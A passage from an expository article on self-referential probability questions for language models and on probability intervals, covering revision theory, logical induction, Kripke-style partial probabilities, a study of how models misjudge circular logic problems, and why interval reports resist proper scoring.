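| Late delivery, 0.8 − 0.5r | 0.533 | 0.65, 0.475, 0.5625, … | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, … |
| Alice's promotion, 1 − r | 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, … | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, … |

For the question without a fixed point, averaging keeps the guesses closer together but doesn't make them converge. If each new guess is the average of the old one and the revised one, the guesses end up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. If each guess moves only a tenth of the way toward the revised one, the guesses end up within about five points of 0.5. Smaller steps keep them even closer to 0.5, but they still keep crossing the threshold.

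Logicians use the same idea to classify sentences. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019) count a sentence as paradoxical if its truth value never settles under repeated revision. Revision leaves "0 = 0" true, while the liar sentence keeps switching between true and false.

Revision also shows why stability is a poor test for circular questions. For "You will report at least 50%", a model that first guesses 49% revises to 0%, and one that first guesses 51% revises to 100%. Two wordings of the question could therefore produce reports 100 points apart, and both would be correct. For an ordinary question, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, a gap that large would mean that at least one report was badly wrong.

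### Banning the sentence or changing the question

The simplest reply to π is that it isn't a proper sentence, so nobody has to assign it a probability. Campbell-Moore describes two systems in which π cannot be built. One is a hierarchy of languages, where each language can express only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. The other treats "the probability of … is at least 0.7" as a prefix to a sentence, like "not".

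Both systems also exclude many harmless sentences. Campbell-Moore's example is "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", which neither system can easily express because it generalises over all of Billy's beliefs. A second problem is that a sentence can be circular by accident. Suppose that Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. His remark applies to itself only if he wins, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it is circular.

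A filter on questions to language models would have the same problem. A user might ask how likely it is that every confidence the model states in a conversation, including this one, will be below 50%. If the model has already stated 90% for an earlier answer, the claim is false and 0% is correct. If all its earlier numbers were below 50%, the question has no correct numerical answer.

A more practical option is to change the question so that the report no longer affects the answer. The company could ask how likely the answer is to be right before anyone checks it, and 70% would be correct. It could also ask for the probability under each possible decision, and the model could reply "95% if someone checks it, 70% if nobody does". For π, the model could reply "It will be true if I report less than 50% and false otherwise", which is correct, complete and more informative than any number or interval.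 But an automatic system can't compare such a conditional reply with a cut-off, and the approach only works if someone notices that the question is circular.

### Allowing the agent slight doubt about its own probabilities

The second reply keeps coherence and the single number but weakens self-knowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, published *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), in which Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász take this approach. The paper presents the result as a "loophole" in a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Roughly, Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own notion of truth, because it would then contain the liar sentence.

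Campbell-Moore explains that Christiano and colleagues' agent has self-knowledge only about open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. If the agent's probability for a claim is strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it is.

This is enough to avoid the contradiction. Suppose the agent gives π a probability of 0.5. It can be certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501. But every open interval that contains 0.5 also contains numbers below 0.5, so the agent never has to be certain whether its probability is below 0.5. It can give that claim a probability of 0.5 too, as coherence requires, because the claim is equivalent to π. No other value works. If the probability were 0.3, for example, the agent would be certain that it was between 0.2 and 0.4, so it would be certain that it was below 0.5, and hence certain of π.

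The agent gives up very little self-knowledge, since it can know its probability to a thousand decimal places. A stranger drawback concerns claims about infinitely many numbers. Campbell-Moore notes that in this construction the agent is certain that some number has a particular property, but for every n it gives probability 0 to the claim that at least one number from 0 to n has it. An agent that searched for such a number would always be certain that a solution existed and that the next million attempts would fail.

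The approach also works better for an internal estimate than for a written report. If a model writes "50%", anyone can see that the number isn't below 50%, which removes the slight doubt that would have prevented the contradiction.

### Letting the probabilities close in on the threshold

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves those probabilities over time. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses.

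The paper considers how the algorithm handles a series of circular statements, one for each day. The statement for day n is "On day n, the price of this statement will be below p", where p is a fixed threshold such as 80 cents. The paper proves that the price on day n approaches p as n grows.

The traders' behaviour explains why. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the statement would be true and traders would make money by buying the share. If it were clearly above, the statement would be false and they would make money by selling. The price must therefore be so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. To an efficient trader, the price looks 80% likely to fall below the threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that your belief in this very claim will be below 80% at ten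 o'clock tomorrow. As ten o'clock approaches, your belief should hover around 80%.

The example also shows that calibration and the Brier score can rank reports differently. Suppose one program behaves like Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, so that its reports are almost exactly 80% and 80% of the statements are true. Its average Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Another program always reports 79%, which makes every statement true and gives it a score of 0.21², or about 0.044. The second program has a much better (lower) Brier score, but it is underconfident by 21 points, and a trader could make unlimited money by buying its shares at 79 cents.

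A guarantee about a long series of questions implies little about any one of them. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm is impractical, that it may converge very slowly, and that it may not yet have learned the pattern for a particular statement on a given day. A model that answers in whole percentages also cannot get arbitrarily close to a threshold.

It could, however, produce a crude version of the same pattern. Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model how likely its stated number is to be below 50%, and it replies 49% half of the time and 50% the other half. If both numbers fall in the same bin, average confidence is 49.5%, accuracy is 50%, and the ECE is only 0.005. But every 49% makes the claim true and every 50% makes it false, so AUROC is 0, the worst possible value. If a bin edge separates the two numbers, the ECE rises to 0.505. Calibration error on circular questions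 can therefore be low even when every report is wrong by about 50 points.

### Giving a range or suspending judgment

Campbell-Moore drops the assumption that π has a single probability. She extends the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which assigns truth values in stages. At first, no sentence about truth has a value, and each stage settles the sentences whose value follows from earlier stages. "It is true that 0 = 0" soon becomes true, while the liar sentence never gets a value. Campbell-Moore does the same for sentences about probability, which may end up with an exact probability or only a range.

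Applying this to π by hand gives the widest possible range. At the start, the probability of π could be anything from 0 to 1. Narrowing this range requires knowing whether π is true, which depends on whether its probability is below 1/2, and that is still undetermined. The same is true at the next stage, so the range remains [0, 1]. This avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't rule out any probability.

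The range can be more informative when only part of a sentence is circular. The sentence "A fair coin lands heads, or π is true" is true if the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 1/2. If the coin lands tails, the sentence is true only if π is. The lower probability is therefore 1/2 and the upper probability is 1. The interval [1/2, 1] separates what the agent knows about the coin from what it cannot settle about π. A single number such as 0.75 would hide that difference, and abstaining would lose the information about the coin.

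Campbell-Moore also keeps a form of self-knowledge. In her version, if it is true that a claim has a probability of at least 0.7, then the agent is certain that it does. It is never settled whether the probability of π is below 1/2, so this principle doesn't apply to π, and the argument for the contradiction cannot start. Her approach can also avoid the strange result about infinitely many numbers, but some statements about the agent's probabilities are never settled either way.

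Bowen reaches a similar report by a different argument. She argues that an agent should suspend judgment about π, which is a definite attitude and not just the absence of one. She represents this attitude with a credal set, a set of probability assignments with none singled out as the right one. If some assignments in the set give π a low probability and others a high one, the agent has no view on whether π is more likely than, say, a fair coin landing heads.

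In Bowen's view, the whole set of assignments describes the agent, who definitely lacks some comparisons. She rejects the idea that one assignment is really the agent's and it is just unclear which. Her view weakens coherence without abandoning it, because every assignment in the set can be coherent even when no single one would be adequate. Some other arguments for imprecise probabilities are unrelated to circular questions.

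### A circular question about the interval itself

Intervals avoid the contradiction because π is about a single probability. A question about the interval can bring it back. Suppose a model has to report a lower and an upper probability for this sentence:

The lower probability reported for this sentence is 0.

If the model reports a lower probability of 0, the sentence is true, and anyone who sees the report can tell, so the correct interval would be [1, 1]. But if the model reports [1, 1], the lower probability is 1, so the sentence is false and the correct interval would be [0, 0]. Reporting [0, 0] makes the sentence true again, so no interval is fully correct.

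The interval [0, 1] is the least bad report. It makes the sentence true and includes 1, the correct probability for a true sentence. Every other interval excludes the correct probability. If the lower bound is above 0, the sentence is false and the interval excludes 0. If the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is below 1, the sentence is true and the interval excludes 1. But [0, 1] poorly describes what the model could know. Once the model has decided to report [0, 1], it can work out that the sentence is certainly true, but it cannot express that certainty with an interval.

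Philosophers call this a revenge problem, because the solution to one paradox supplies the material for a new one. Bowen expects it and constructs a version for her own proposal, using a sentence about what the agent's credal set contains. She argues that the agent should respond with an indeterminate attitude, which she represents as a set of credal sets. A new problematic sentence can then be written about that attitude, and she gives the same kind of reply one level higher, and so on. Each sentence can be answered at a higher level, but no single level can handle all of them.

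Reporting intervals instead of single numbers helps with questions about numbers, but a circular question can be written for any report format that allows more than one reply, as long as the question can refer to the reply. Giving no answer avoids a false report, but it also leaves out things that are easy to know, such as that the sentence above would be true if the model reported [0, 1].

### How language models handle circular statements

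All of these proposals are about idealised agents. *When Self-Reference Fails to Close* (Bae, 2026) tested how real models respond to statements that refer to themselves or to each other. The first version of the study gave 300 prompts to four open models with 8 to 71 billion parameters. Paradoxical prompts led to contradictory output 34 to 56 percentage points more often than control prompts. But Bae counted output as contradictory if it contained both affirmative and negative words, and a correct explanation of the liar sentence would usually contain both.

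*Phantom Paradoxes*, a revised version from October 2026, has a much better design. Bae wrote small logic problems in which several statements refer to each other's truth, and asked the models to classify one statement as true, false, undetermined or inconsistent. "Inconsistent" was correct only if no assignment of true and false satisfied all the conditions. The main comparison used 56 groups of problems that have exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" was always wrong.

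A simple problem of this kind could have two statements:

- A: "A and B are both true or both false."
- B: "A is true."

If A is true, then A and B match, so B is true. If A is false, then they don't match, so B is true. B is true either way, and since B is the claim that A is true, A is also true. The statements refer to each other, but they aren't paradoxical.

Each problem had a non-circular version, in which Bae replaced the references that made it circular with their values in the solution. In the example, B could become "True is true", and A could become "True and B are both true or both false". The solution and the correct answer stay the same, but a reader can work out B first and then A. The table shows each model's results on 112 problems of each type.

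| Model | Wrongly "inconsistent", circular | Wrongly "inconsistent", twin | Correct, circular | Correct, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69 | 5 | 19 | 79 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 62 | 49 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 9 | 34 | 93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 1 | 72 | 110 |

On average, the models wrongly found an inconsistency 31.0 percentage points more often in the circular problems than in their non-circular twins, with a 95% interval from 25.9 to 36.2. The difference was in the same direction for all four models, but it was not statistically significant for Llama-3.2-11B, which also called many of the twins inconsistent.

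Two other explanations are unlikely. The first is that the circular problems were harder. Bae also rewrote the problems as ordinary logical constraints, with no statements about truth, and the models answered only 18% of these correctly, compared with 32% of the circular versions. Yet they called the constraints inconsistent 36.4 points less often, and their most common mistake was to say that the answer was undetermined. The second explanation is that circular text is unusual and confuses the models, but every model's token probabilities were on average higher for the circular problems than for the twins.

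Bae concludes that when models cannot work out the value of a statement about truth, they treat this as a sign of contradiction. This rule of thumb is correct for the liar sentence but wrong for every circular problem with a solution. Evidence from the models' internal activity supports this conclusion only in part. The correct answer was harder to read from that activity in the circular problems than in the twins, but it was about as hard to read in the constraint versions, which the models seldom called inconsistent. The first version also reported that attention spread much more widely over the text in paradoxical prompts, but this result did not reappear when Bae compared circular problems with closely matched twins.

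Individual verdicts were also rather unstable. When Bae reran 256 of the problems one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 got the same verdict as before, even though the models always picked the most probable token, which should have made the verdicts repeatable. Running problems one at a time slightly alters the rounding in the computation, and in a long piece of reasoning this can lead to a different conclusion. The average difference between circular problems and twins barely changed, so the general tendency is much better established than any single verdict.

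Bae's experiment is only indirectly relevant to stated confidence. The models gave verdicts rather than probabilities. The problems were circular in content, but the truth of their statements, unlike that of "You will report at least 50%", did not depend on the models' replies. The four models are also fairly small and not specialised in reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate, reasoned at length and wrongly found an inconsistency in only 14 of 112 circular problems, so stronger models may make this mistake less often.

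Bae's work and the philosophical proposals therefore leave open how language models report confidence when the report affects the answer. Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by asking a model for three probabilities: that the number it gives in reply will be below 50%, that the number it gives in reply will be at least 50%, and that a number already chosen by another program is at least 50%. If Bae's result carries over, models would often call the second question a paradox or reply 50%, although 0% and 100% are both correct answers and a reply of 50% makes the claim certainly true.

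## What a probability interval says, and the arguments for and against it

The interval [0, 1] let an idealised agent respond to a circular sentence without contradicting itself. Most questions aren't circular, and an agent can always answer those with a single number without contradiction, so avoiding contradiction isn't a reason to use intervals for them. Supporters of intervals mostly argue instead that some evidence is too thin or too mixed to justify an exact probability.

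### Lower and upper probabilities

If a model's probability interval for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is 60% to 80%, its interval for the opposite claim must be 20% to 40%, because the upper probability of a claim is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite.

An interval usually summarises a credal set, the set of probability assignments that Bowen uses to represent suspended judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each assign an exact probability to every claim. The lower probability is the lowest that any member gives, and the upper probability is the highest. Each member updates its probabilities in the usual way when new evidence arrives.

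An interval leaves out some of the information in the credal set it summarizes. For a coin of unknown bias, heads and tails both get the interval [0, 1], which doesn't show that each member's two probabilities add up to 1. An interval can also include numbers that no member holds. *Scoring imprecise credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) describes a coin from a factory that makes only two kinds, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. The credal set contains only 1/4 and 3/4, but the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 also contains 1/2.

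When exactly one of several answers is right, their lower probabilities must add up to at most 1 and their upper probabilities to at least 1. Otherwise, no assignment of exact probabilities lies inside all the intervals. For example, lower probabilities of 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.2 for Melbourne are inconsistent because they add up to 1.1. A stricter condition is that each endpoint must be reached by some assignment that lies inside all the intervals. If Sydney's lower probability is 0.2 and Melbourne's is 0.1, Canberra's probability can't exceed 0.7, so an upper probability of 0.9 for Canberra should be lowered to 0.7.

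A possibility function is a simpler way to produce intervals. It gives each option a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one option at 1. A claim's upper probability is the highest degree among the options that would make it true. Its lower probability is 1 minus the highest degree among the options that would make it false. If Canberra has degree 1, Sydney 0.4 and Melbourne 0.2, the intervals are 0.6 to 1 for Canberra, 0 to 0.4 for Sydney and 0 to 0.2 for Melbourne. But every interval has to start at 0 or end at 1, so a possibility function can't express "60% to 80%".

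### Ignorance and indifference

A probability interval can distinguish indifference from ignorance, which a single number can't. Suppose someone has watched a coin land heads in about half of several hundred tosses, and knows nothing about a second coin. If they have to give a single number for heads on the next toss, they will probably say 50% for both. That number expresses indifference about the first coin, because the evidence shows that heads and tails are about equally likely, but ignorance about the second, because they have no evidence favouring either side. If they can give intervals, the first coin gets exactly 0.5, or very nearly, and the second gets [0, 1].

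Adding a cent to one of two bets can show whether someone is indifferent between them or can't compare them. Someone who is indifferent will then prefer the bet with the extra cent, while someone who can't compare them may still be undecided.

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which ignorance affects what people do. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No exact probabilities fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Intervals fit both if people always pick the bet whose lowest possible probability is higher. The probability is exactly 1/3 for red and between 0 and 2/3 for blue, while it is exactly 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and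 between 1/3 and 1 for "red or yellow".

This doesn't prove that the choices are rational, or even that ignorance explains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some experiments found the pattern was rarer than researchers usually assume. It also describes a different explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who suggest that people suspect the person offering the bet has rigged the unknown part.

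Supporters of single numbers can also tell the two coins apart by how much each 50% would change with new evidence. If every possible bias of the second coin is equally likely, three heads in a row raise the probability of heads on its next toss from 50% to 80%, but the same result barely changes the probability for the first coin. However, this difference appears only once evidence arrives, and it gives no reason to prefer one coin when betting on the next toss.

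### Intervals, ranges and numbers that vary

A range for a quantity looks like a probability interval but is easier to check. If a model says that Sydney is 200 to 300 kilometres from Canberra, anyone with a map can check whether the true distance is in that range. But if it says the probability that Canberra is the capital is 60% to 80%, nobody can look up the true probability. The claim is either true, which corresponds to a probability of 1, or false, which corresponds to 0, and both values are outside the interval.

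A probability interval is also different from the spread of a model's answers to the same question asked repeatedly. The five wordings of the Canberra question produced numbers from 0.72 to 0.90, but the model never gave "72% to 90%" as an answer. The spread measures how unstable the single number is, which can have little to do with how much evidence the model has. A model that answers 50% every time about a coin of unknown bias has no spread, even though it has no evidence about the bias. Another model could have excellent evidence for an answer and still give numbers that change with the wording.

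The philosopher Isaac Levi drew a similar distinction for people. Someone may have an exact degree of belief that they can't introspect or report accurately, or they may have no exact degree of belief. Better questioning could shrink the interval in the first case, where it describes a measurement error, but not in the second. The distinction matters for Ellsberg's choices because if people did have one exact probability within the interval, at least one of the two popular choices would still be a mistake.

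### The case for intervals

Supporters of intervals often use an example invented by Elga, a philosopher who opposes intervals. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence doesn't seem to favour 44% over 21% or 78% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. With a coin, one can appeal to the symmetry between heads and tails, but the bag has no obvious symmetry.

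*Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr, 2019) quotes and criticises an argument by the philosopher Jim Joyce that even the symmetry of a coin leads to overly specific beliefs. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and treats every bias as equally likely. Then every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. Seventeen of these 101 numbers are below 17, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101, or about 16.8%. The probability of rolling a one with a fair die is 1/6, or about 16.7%. This person should therefore think it a mistake to bet on rolling a one instead of on fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubts that knowing nothing about a coin can justify such a fine judgment.

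The probability assigned under ignorance also depends on how the quantity is described. Suppose we know only that a car took between one and two hours to drive 100 kilometres. If all durations are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half, which means an average speed above 66.7 km/h. But if all speeds from 50 to 100 km/h are equally likely, the chance of a speed above 66.7 km/h is 67%. Duration and speed describe the same trip, so choosing a single probability means favouring one description for no reason, whereas a credal set can include both probabilities.

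Even exact probabilities can lead to an interval. If one answer has an 80% chance of being right and another has a 70% chance, the chance that both are right depends on how their errors are related. In general, if the two probabilities are a and b, the probability that both are right is between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b), which here is 50% to 70%. The product of the two, 56%, is correct only if the errors are independent. If nobody knows whether they are, we can conclude only that the chance is between 50% and 70%.

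These arguments differ in strength. The last is simple mathematics, and anyone who reports 56% is adding an assumption. The toothpaste and coin arguments rely on the intuition that a report should be no more definite than its evidence, and opponents reject that intuition or interpret it differently.

### Choosing with an interval

Someone who uses probability intervals to choose between options also needs a rule for comparing them. The three simplest rules compare lower probabilities, upper probabilities or midpoints. Suppose a company can publish only one of three answers, each to a different question, and wants the one most likely to be right.

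| Answer | Lower probability | Upper probability | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| B | 30% | 96% | 63% |
| C | 50% | 84% | 67% |

The company would publish A if it went by the lower probability, B if it went by the upper, and C if it went by the midpoint. The lower probability suits cases where mistakes do serious harm, because it protects against the worst case the evidence allows. The upper probability suits cases where mistakes do little harm and missing a good answer does more. The midpoint ignores the interval's width, so an answer at exactly 50% and one at 0% to 100% rank equally.

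More cautious rules never overstate the evidence, but they leave open what the company should publish. Under one rule, A ranks above C only if every member of the credal set gives A the higher probability. Here, some members could give A 62% and C 55%, while others give A 62% and C 80%, so neither answer ranks above the other. Another rule permits any option that is best under at least one member, which could be all three.

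### Turning down a sure gain

Elga used this difficulty to argue in 2010 that rational agents need exact probabilities. Suppose someone knows they will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both bets gains $5 however the coin lands, so it seems irrational to refuse both.

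An agent that has an exact probability p for heads and maximises its average winnings will never refuse both bets. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, and bet B is worth 25p − 10. These add up to 5, so at least one is positive. But if the agent's probability for heads is the interval [0, 1], each bet's average value could be anything from −$10 to $15. A rule that permits refusing a bet whenever some probability in the interval gives it a negative average value lets the agent turn down A and then B. Elga argued that no good rule for intervals could forbid refusing both.

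That claim was too strong, because some rules do forbid refusing both bets, as Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich pointed out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Carr gives the example of choosing the option with the best worst-case average. An agent that follows this rule and looks ahead will not refuse both bets. If it takes A, it will also take B, because having both guarantees $5 while with A alone it could lose $10. If it refuses A, it will refuse B as well, because with B alone it could also lose $10. Taking A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent takes A. An agent that applied the rule to each bet in isolation would refuse both.

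Bradley and Steele reply instead that it can be reasonable for a rule to permit refusing both bets, even if it shouldn't require it. They also argue that Elga's reasoning would imply that all values must be comparable, which few people would accept. People often can't rank two options because they value them in different ways, and a series of such choices can also leave them worse off than they needed to be. The objection therefore shows that users of intervals have to consider related decisions together, but not that intervals misdescribe the evidence.

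### When evidence fails to narrow an interval

Learning more about a claim should usually narrow its interval. If the interval starts at [0, 1], however, ordinary updating never narrows it. Suppose a piece of evidence is nine times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A member of the credal set who started with probability p now has

9p / (9p + 1 − p)

A member at 10% moves up to 50%, but members at 0% and 100% stay where they are. For every number in between, some member ends up there, so the interval is still [0, 1] no matter how much of this evidence there is.

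The statistician Peter Walley accepted the result. In his view, [0, 1] represents complete ignorance, a trivial state that nobody should expect to be useful in practice, and someone who starts with a slightly narrower interval can still learn. If the interval starts at 1% to 99%, for example, three independent pieces of evidence like the one above raise the lower end to 88% and the upper end to very nearly 100%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes instead that [0, 1] is never a legitimate state of belief. Either reply works for most questions, but both weaken the suggestion that [0, 1] is the right report for a coin of unknown bias, at least if the reporter hopes to learn from the tosses.

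An interval can also get wider, which is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin and a claim, X, about which someone knows nothing, so their probability for X is [0, 1]. A friend who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the person's probability of heads is exactly 1/2. Then the coin lands with "X" facing up. It has landed heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads is now also [0, 1]. The same would happen if it landed with "not X" facing up. The person therefore knows before the toss that seeing the result will change their probability of heads from 1/2 to [0, 1].

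Defenders reply that each probability function in the credal set is updated correctly. If a function gives X a probability near 1, seeing "X" should greatly raise its probability of heads, and if it gives X a low probability, seeing "X" should lower its probability of heads. Similarly, a group of people with different opinions about X would agree about heads at first and then disagree, without anyone making a mistake. If this is right, the width of an interval doesn't reliably measure how much evidence there is. Conflicting evidence causes the same problem, because two reliable witnesses who contradict each other may justify a wide interval even though they provide plenty of information.

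Dilation also reveals a problem with choosing by the worst case, the rule that answers Elga's argument. Suppose someone can bet on heads in White's example, winning $15 or losing $10. Before looking at the coin, they would take the bet because it is worth $2.50 on average. After looking, they would refuse it because the worst case is a loss of $10. Someone who foresaw this would decline to look at the coin, and Carr counts such refusals of free information against the rule.

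### Uncertainty about what to believe

Carr argues that imprecise evidence never requires imprecise belief. Her first objection is that intervals are also too precise, because each one needs two exact endpoints. If nothing in the toothpaste example justifies 44% over 45%, nothing justifies an interval from 20% to 80% over one from 20% to 80.001% either. Supporters of intervals could avoid this problem by reporting [0, 1] whenever they don't know the objective chances, but people almost never know those, so nearly every uncertain belief would be [0, 1].

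A natural repair is to replace the sharp endpoints with weights that differ between probabilities and decrease gradually towards 0 and 1. The best interpretation Carr finds for these weights is that they measure how confident the agent is that the evidence supports each probability. But an agent with exact probabilities can have that kind of confidence too. For example, it can assign 50% to heads while being very unsure whether its evidence supports 50%. On her view, imprecise evidence calls for uncertainty about what it is rational to believe, and the belief about the coin can stay exact.

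This also answers the objection that giving a single number claims too much. Someone can give heads 50% without claiming that the coin is fair, and can add that it probably isn't. Carr replies in the same way to Joyce's comparison with the die. The agent has an exact probability for fewer than 17 heads but can doubt that the evidence justifies that probability, so it needn't think that betting on the die would clearly be a mistake. She adds that the interval loses information, since [0, 1] includes every possible bias without showing which ones the agent finds more plausible.

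The first of two main replies is that exact endpoints may be a harmless simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares models of belief to models of motion. One can ignore the moon when calculating the path of a cannonball but not when predicting tides, and one can include the moon without including Venus. Similarly, a set of probabilities may be detailed enough for some purposes even though a set of sets would be more realistic. Someone who gives this practical defence grants that evidence rarely determines the endpoints. The defence is also weaker when someone compares a reported interval with a cut-off, because moving the lower probability from 0.80 to 0.79 can change a decision just as moving a single number can.

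The other reply is that the extra uncertainty doesn't affect a bet on a single toss if the agent averages the candidate probabilities by their weights and acts on the result. The agent then treats the fair coin and the unknown one alike, so it can't make both of Ellsberg's popular choices. Carr can accept this, because she thinks people should base bets on their probability for heads, not on their doubts about that probability. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether it is reasonable to avoid a bet just because the probability of winning is unknown.

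Carr's proposal also has a practical drawback. She says that an agent facing imprecise evidence should withhold judgment about which exact probability is rational, so her view doesn't determine what number to report for the toothpaste. In a written report, though, the two sides differ less than they seem to. "50%, but a few tosses would change this a lot" expresses much the same ignorance as an interval, and it gives the reader a number to act on.

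### Why honest intervals are hard to reward

A single event can almost never refute a probability interval. If a model gives the answer "Canberra" a probability of 60% to 80% and the answer turns out to be wrong, the report wasn't necessarily mistaken, since it allowed at least a 20% chance of error. The same is true of a report of 70%, but the Brier score gives that report a penalty of 0.49, and honest reporting has the lowest expected penalty. Intervals have no obvious equivalent to this scoring rule. One could check whether 60% to 80% of many such answers are right, but an agent that always reported [0, 1] would pass every check of this kind.

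One could try penalizing width. Suppose the penalty is the Brier score of whichever number in the interval is closest to the outcome, plus a constant multiplied by the interval's width. The table shows the penalty for three reports about whether a coin will land heads, with two different constants. Each report is symmetrical around 50%, so the penalty is the same for heads and tails.

| Report | Penalty with a charge of 0.2 | Penalty with a charge of 0.5 |
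|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Someone who knows the coin is fair should report 50%, and someone who knows nothing about it should report 0% to 100%. But any given report carries the same penalty for both, because the penalty doesn't depend on how the coin lands. With the low charge, both would do better by reporting 20% to 80%, and with the high charge, both would do better by reporting 50%. No charge makes the honest report best for both.

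Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that this problem is general: no real-valued score for intervals is strictly proper, meaning that it makes the honest report better than every other. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give a slightly more general version with all its assumptions. They show that the following conditions can't all hold:

- the possible reports include all intervals between 0 and 1
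- the penalty is a single number that isn't negative
- it depends only on the report and on whether the claim is true
- it changes smoothly, without jumps, as the endpoints change
- if one report is acceptable, so is any other that does at least as well whatever the truth
- from the point of view of someone with a given interval, only that interval is acceptable

We can see why by gradually changing an interval from 20–60% to 30–60%, then to 30–70%, 20–70%, and back to 20–60%. These changes trace a loop of intervals. The penalty for a true claim changes without jumps and ends where it began, so two different intervals on the loop must have the same penalty if the claim is true. One of these two has a penalty at least as low as the other's if the claim is false. It therefore does at least as well whether the claim is true or false, so someone whose honest report is the other interval has no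 reason to prefer reporting that one. The argument doesn't apply to single numbers because they lie on a line from 0 to 1, which has no loops.

Dropping the smoothness condition doesn't help much. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the penalty would then have to jump almost everywhere, so a tiny change to an interval could change its penalty sharply. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. Joyce would measure an interval's inaccuracy by a set of numbers instead of a single number. With the Brier score, the inaccuracy of "1/3 to 2/3" for a true claim would be every number from 0.11 to 0.44. But such sets often overlap, so it may be unclear which of two reports did better.

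Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drop the last condition. They require only that people find their own interval acceptable, not that they reject all others. Many scores satisfy this, including useless ones that give every report the same penalty, so Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add some modest requirements. For example, if every number in one interval is closer to the truth than every number in another, the first must get the lower penalty. They then prove that any such score treats each interval as a single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, [0, 1] always gets the same penalty as exactly 50%, so the score gives people no reason to choose the honest one of the two.

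They don't take this as an argument against intervals, because they think intervals describe the quality of someone's evidence, not the accuracy of their beliefs. They give the example of a historian who knows that US president Chester Arthur had mutton-chop whiskers, and a man who believes it only because he thinks every 19th-century president did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian has much better evidence. The position is coherent, but it leaves anyone training or testing a reporter without a score that encourages honest intervals.

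Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, argue that the earlier impossibility results arise partly because a forecaster with an interval can't decide between reports on its own. They propose that the user of the forecast disclose the rule they will use to turn the interval into a decision, so that the forecaster can choose its report by the same rule. They note that Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) also included the user, but only one who prepares for the worst case. A forecaster that knows the exact rule can manipulate its report, however, so Singh and colleagues have the user announce only the probability of picking each of several rules. They report that a score based on this random choice is strictly proper for intervals.

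In a simplified version, a company announces that it will toss a coin to decide whether to act on the lower or the upper probability, and that the forecaster's penalty will be the Brier score of the number the company uses. If the forecaster's honest interval is 50% to 70% and it adopts the company's rule as its own, it treats the chance as 50% when the company uses the lower number and as 70% when the company uses the upper one. It then expects the lowest penalty if it states both numbers honestly. If the company had announced that it would always use the lower number, the forecaster could have stated any upper number without affecting its penalty.

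The argument depends mostly on the forecaster's willingness to adopt the company's rule. In this version, reporting 50% to 70% has an average penalty of 0.17 if the claim is true and 0.37 if it is false. Reporting exactly 60% has penalties of 0.16 and 0.36, which are lower in both cases. A forecaster that simply minimised its average penalty would therefore report a single number. Training a language model with this simplified score would also push it towards single numbers, because training lowers the average penalty and gives the model no reason to think as the company does.

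## What happens when models report probability intervals, bands or words

A model can give a probability as an interval, such as "60% to 80%", instead of a single number, such as "70%". No known scoring rule reliably rewards a model for choosing its interval honestly, so only experiments can show whether such intervals are useful. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked models for intervals and compared them with single numbers.

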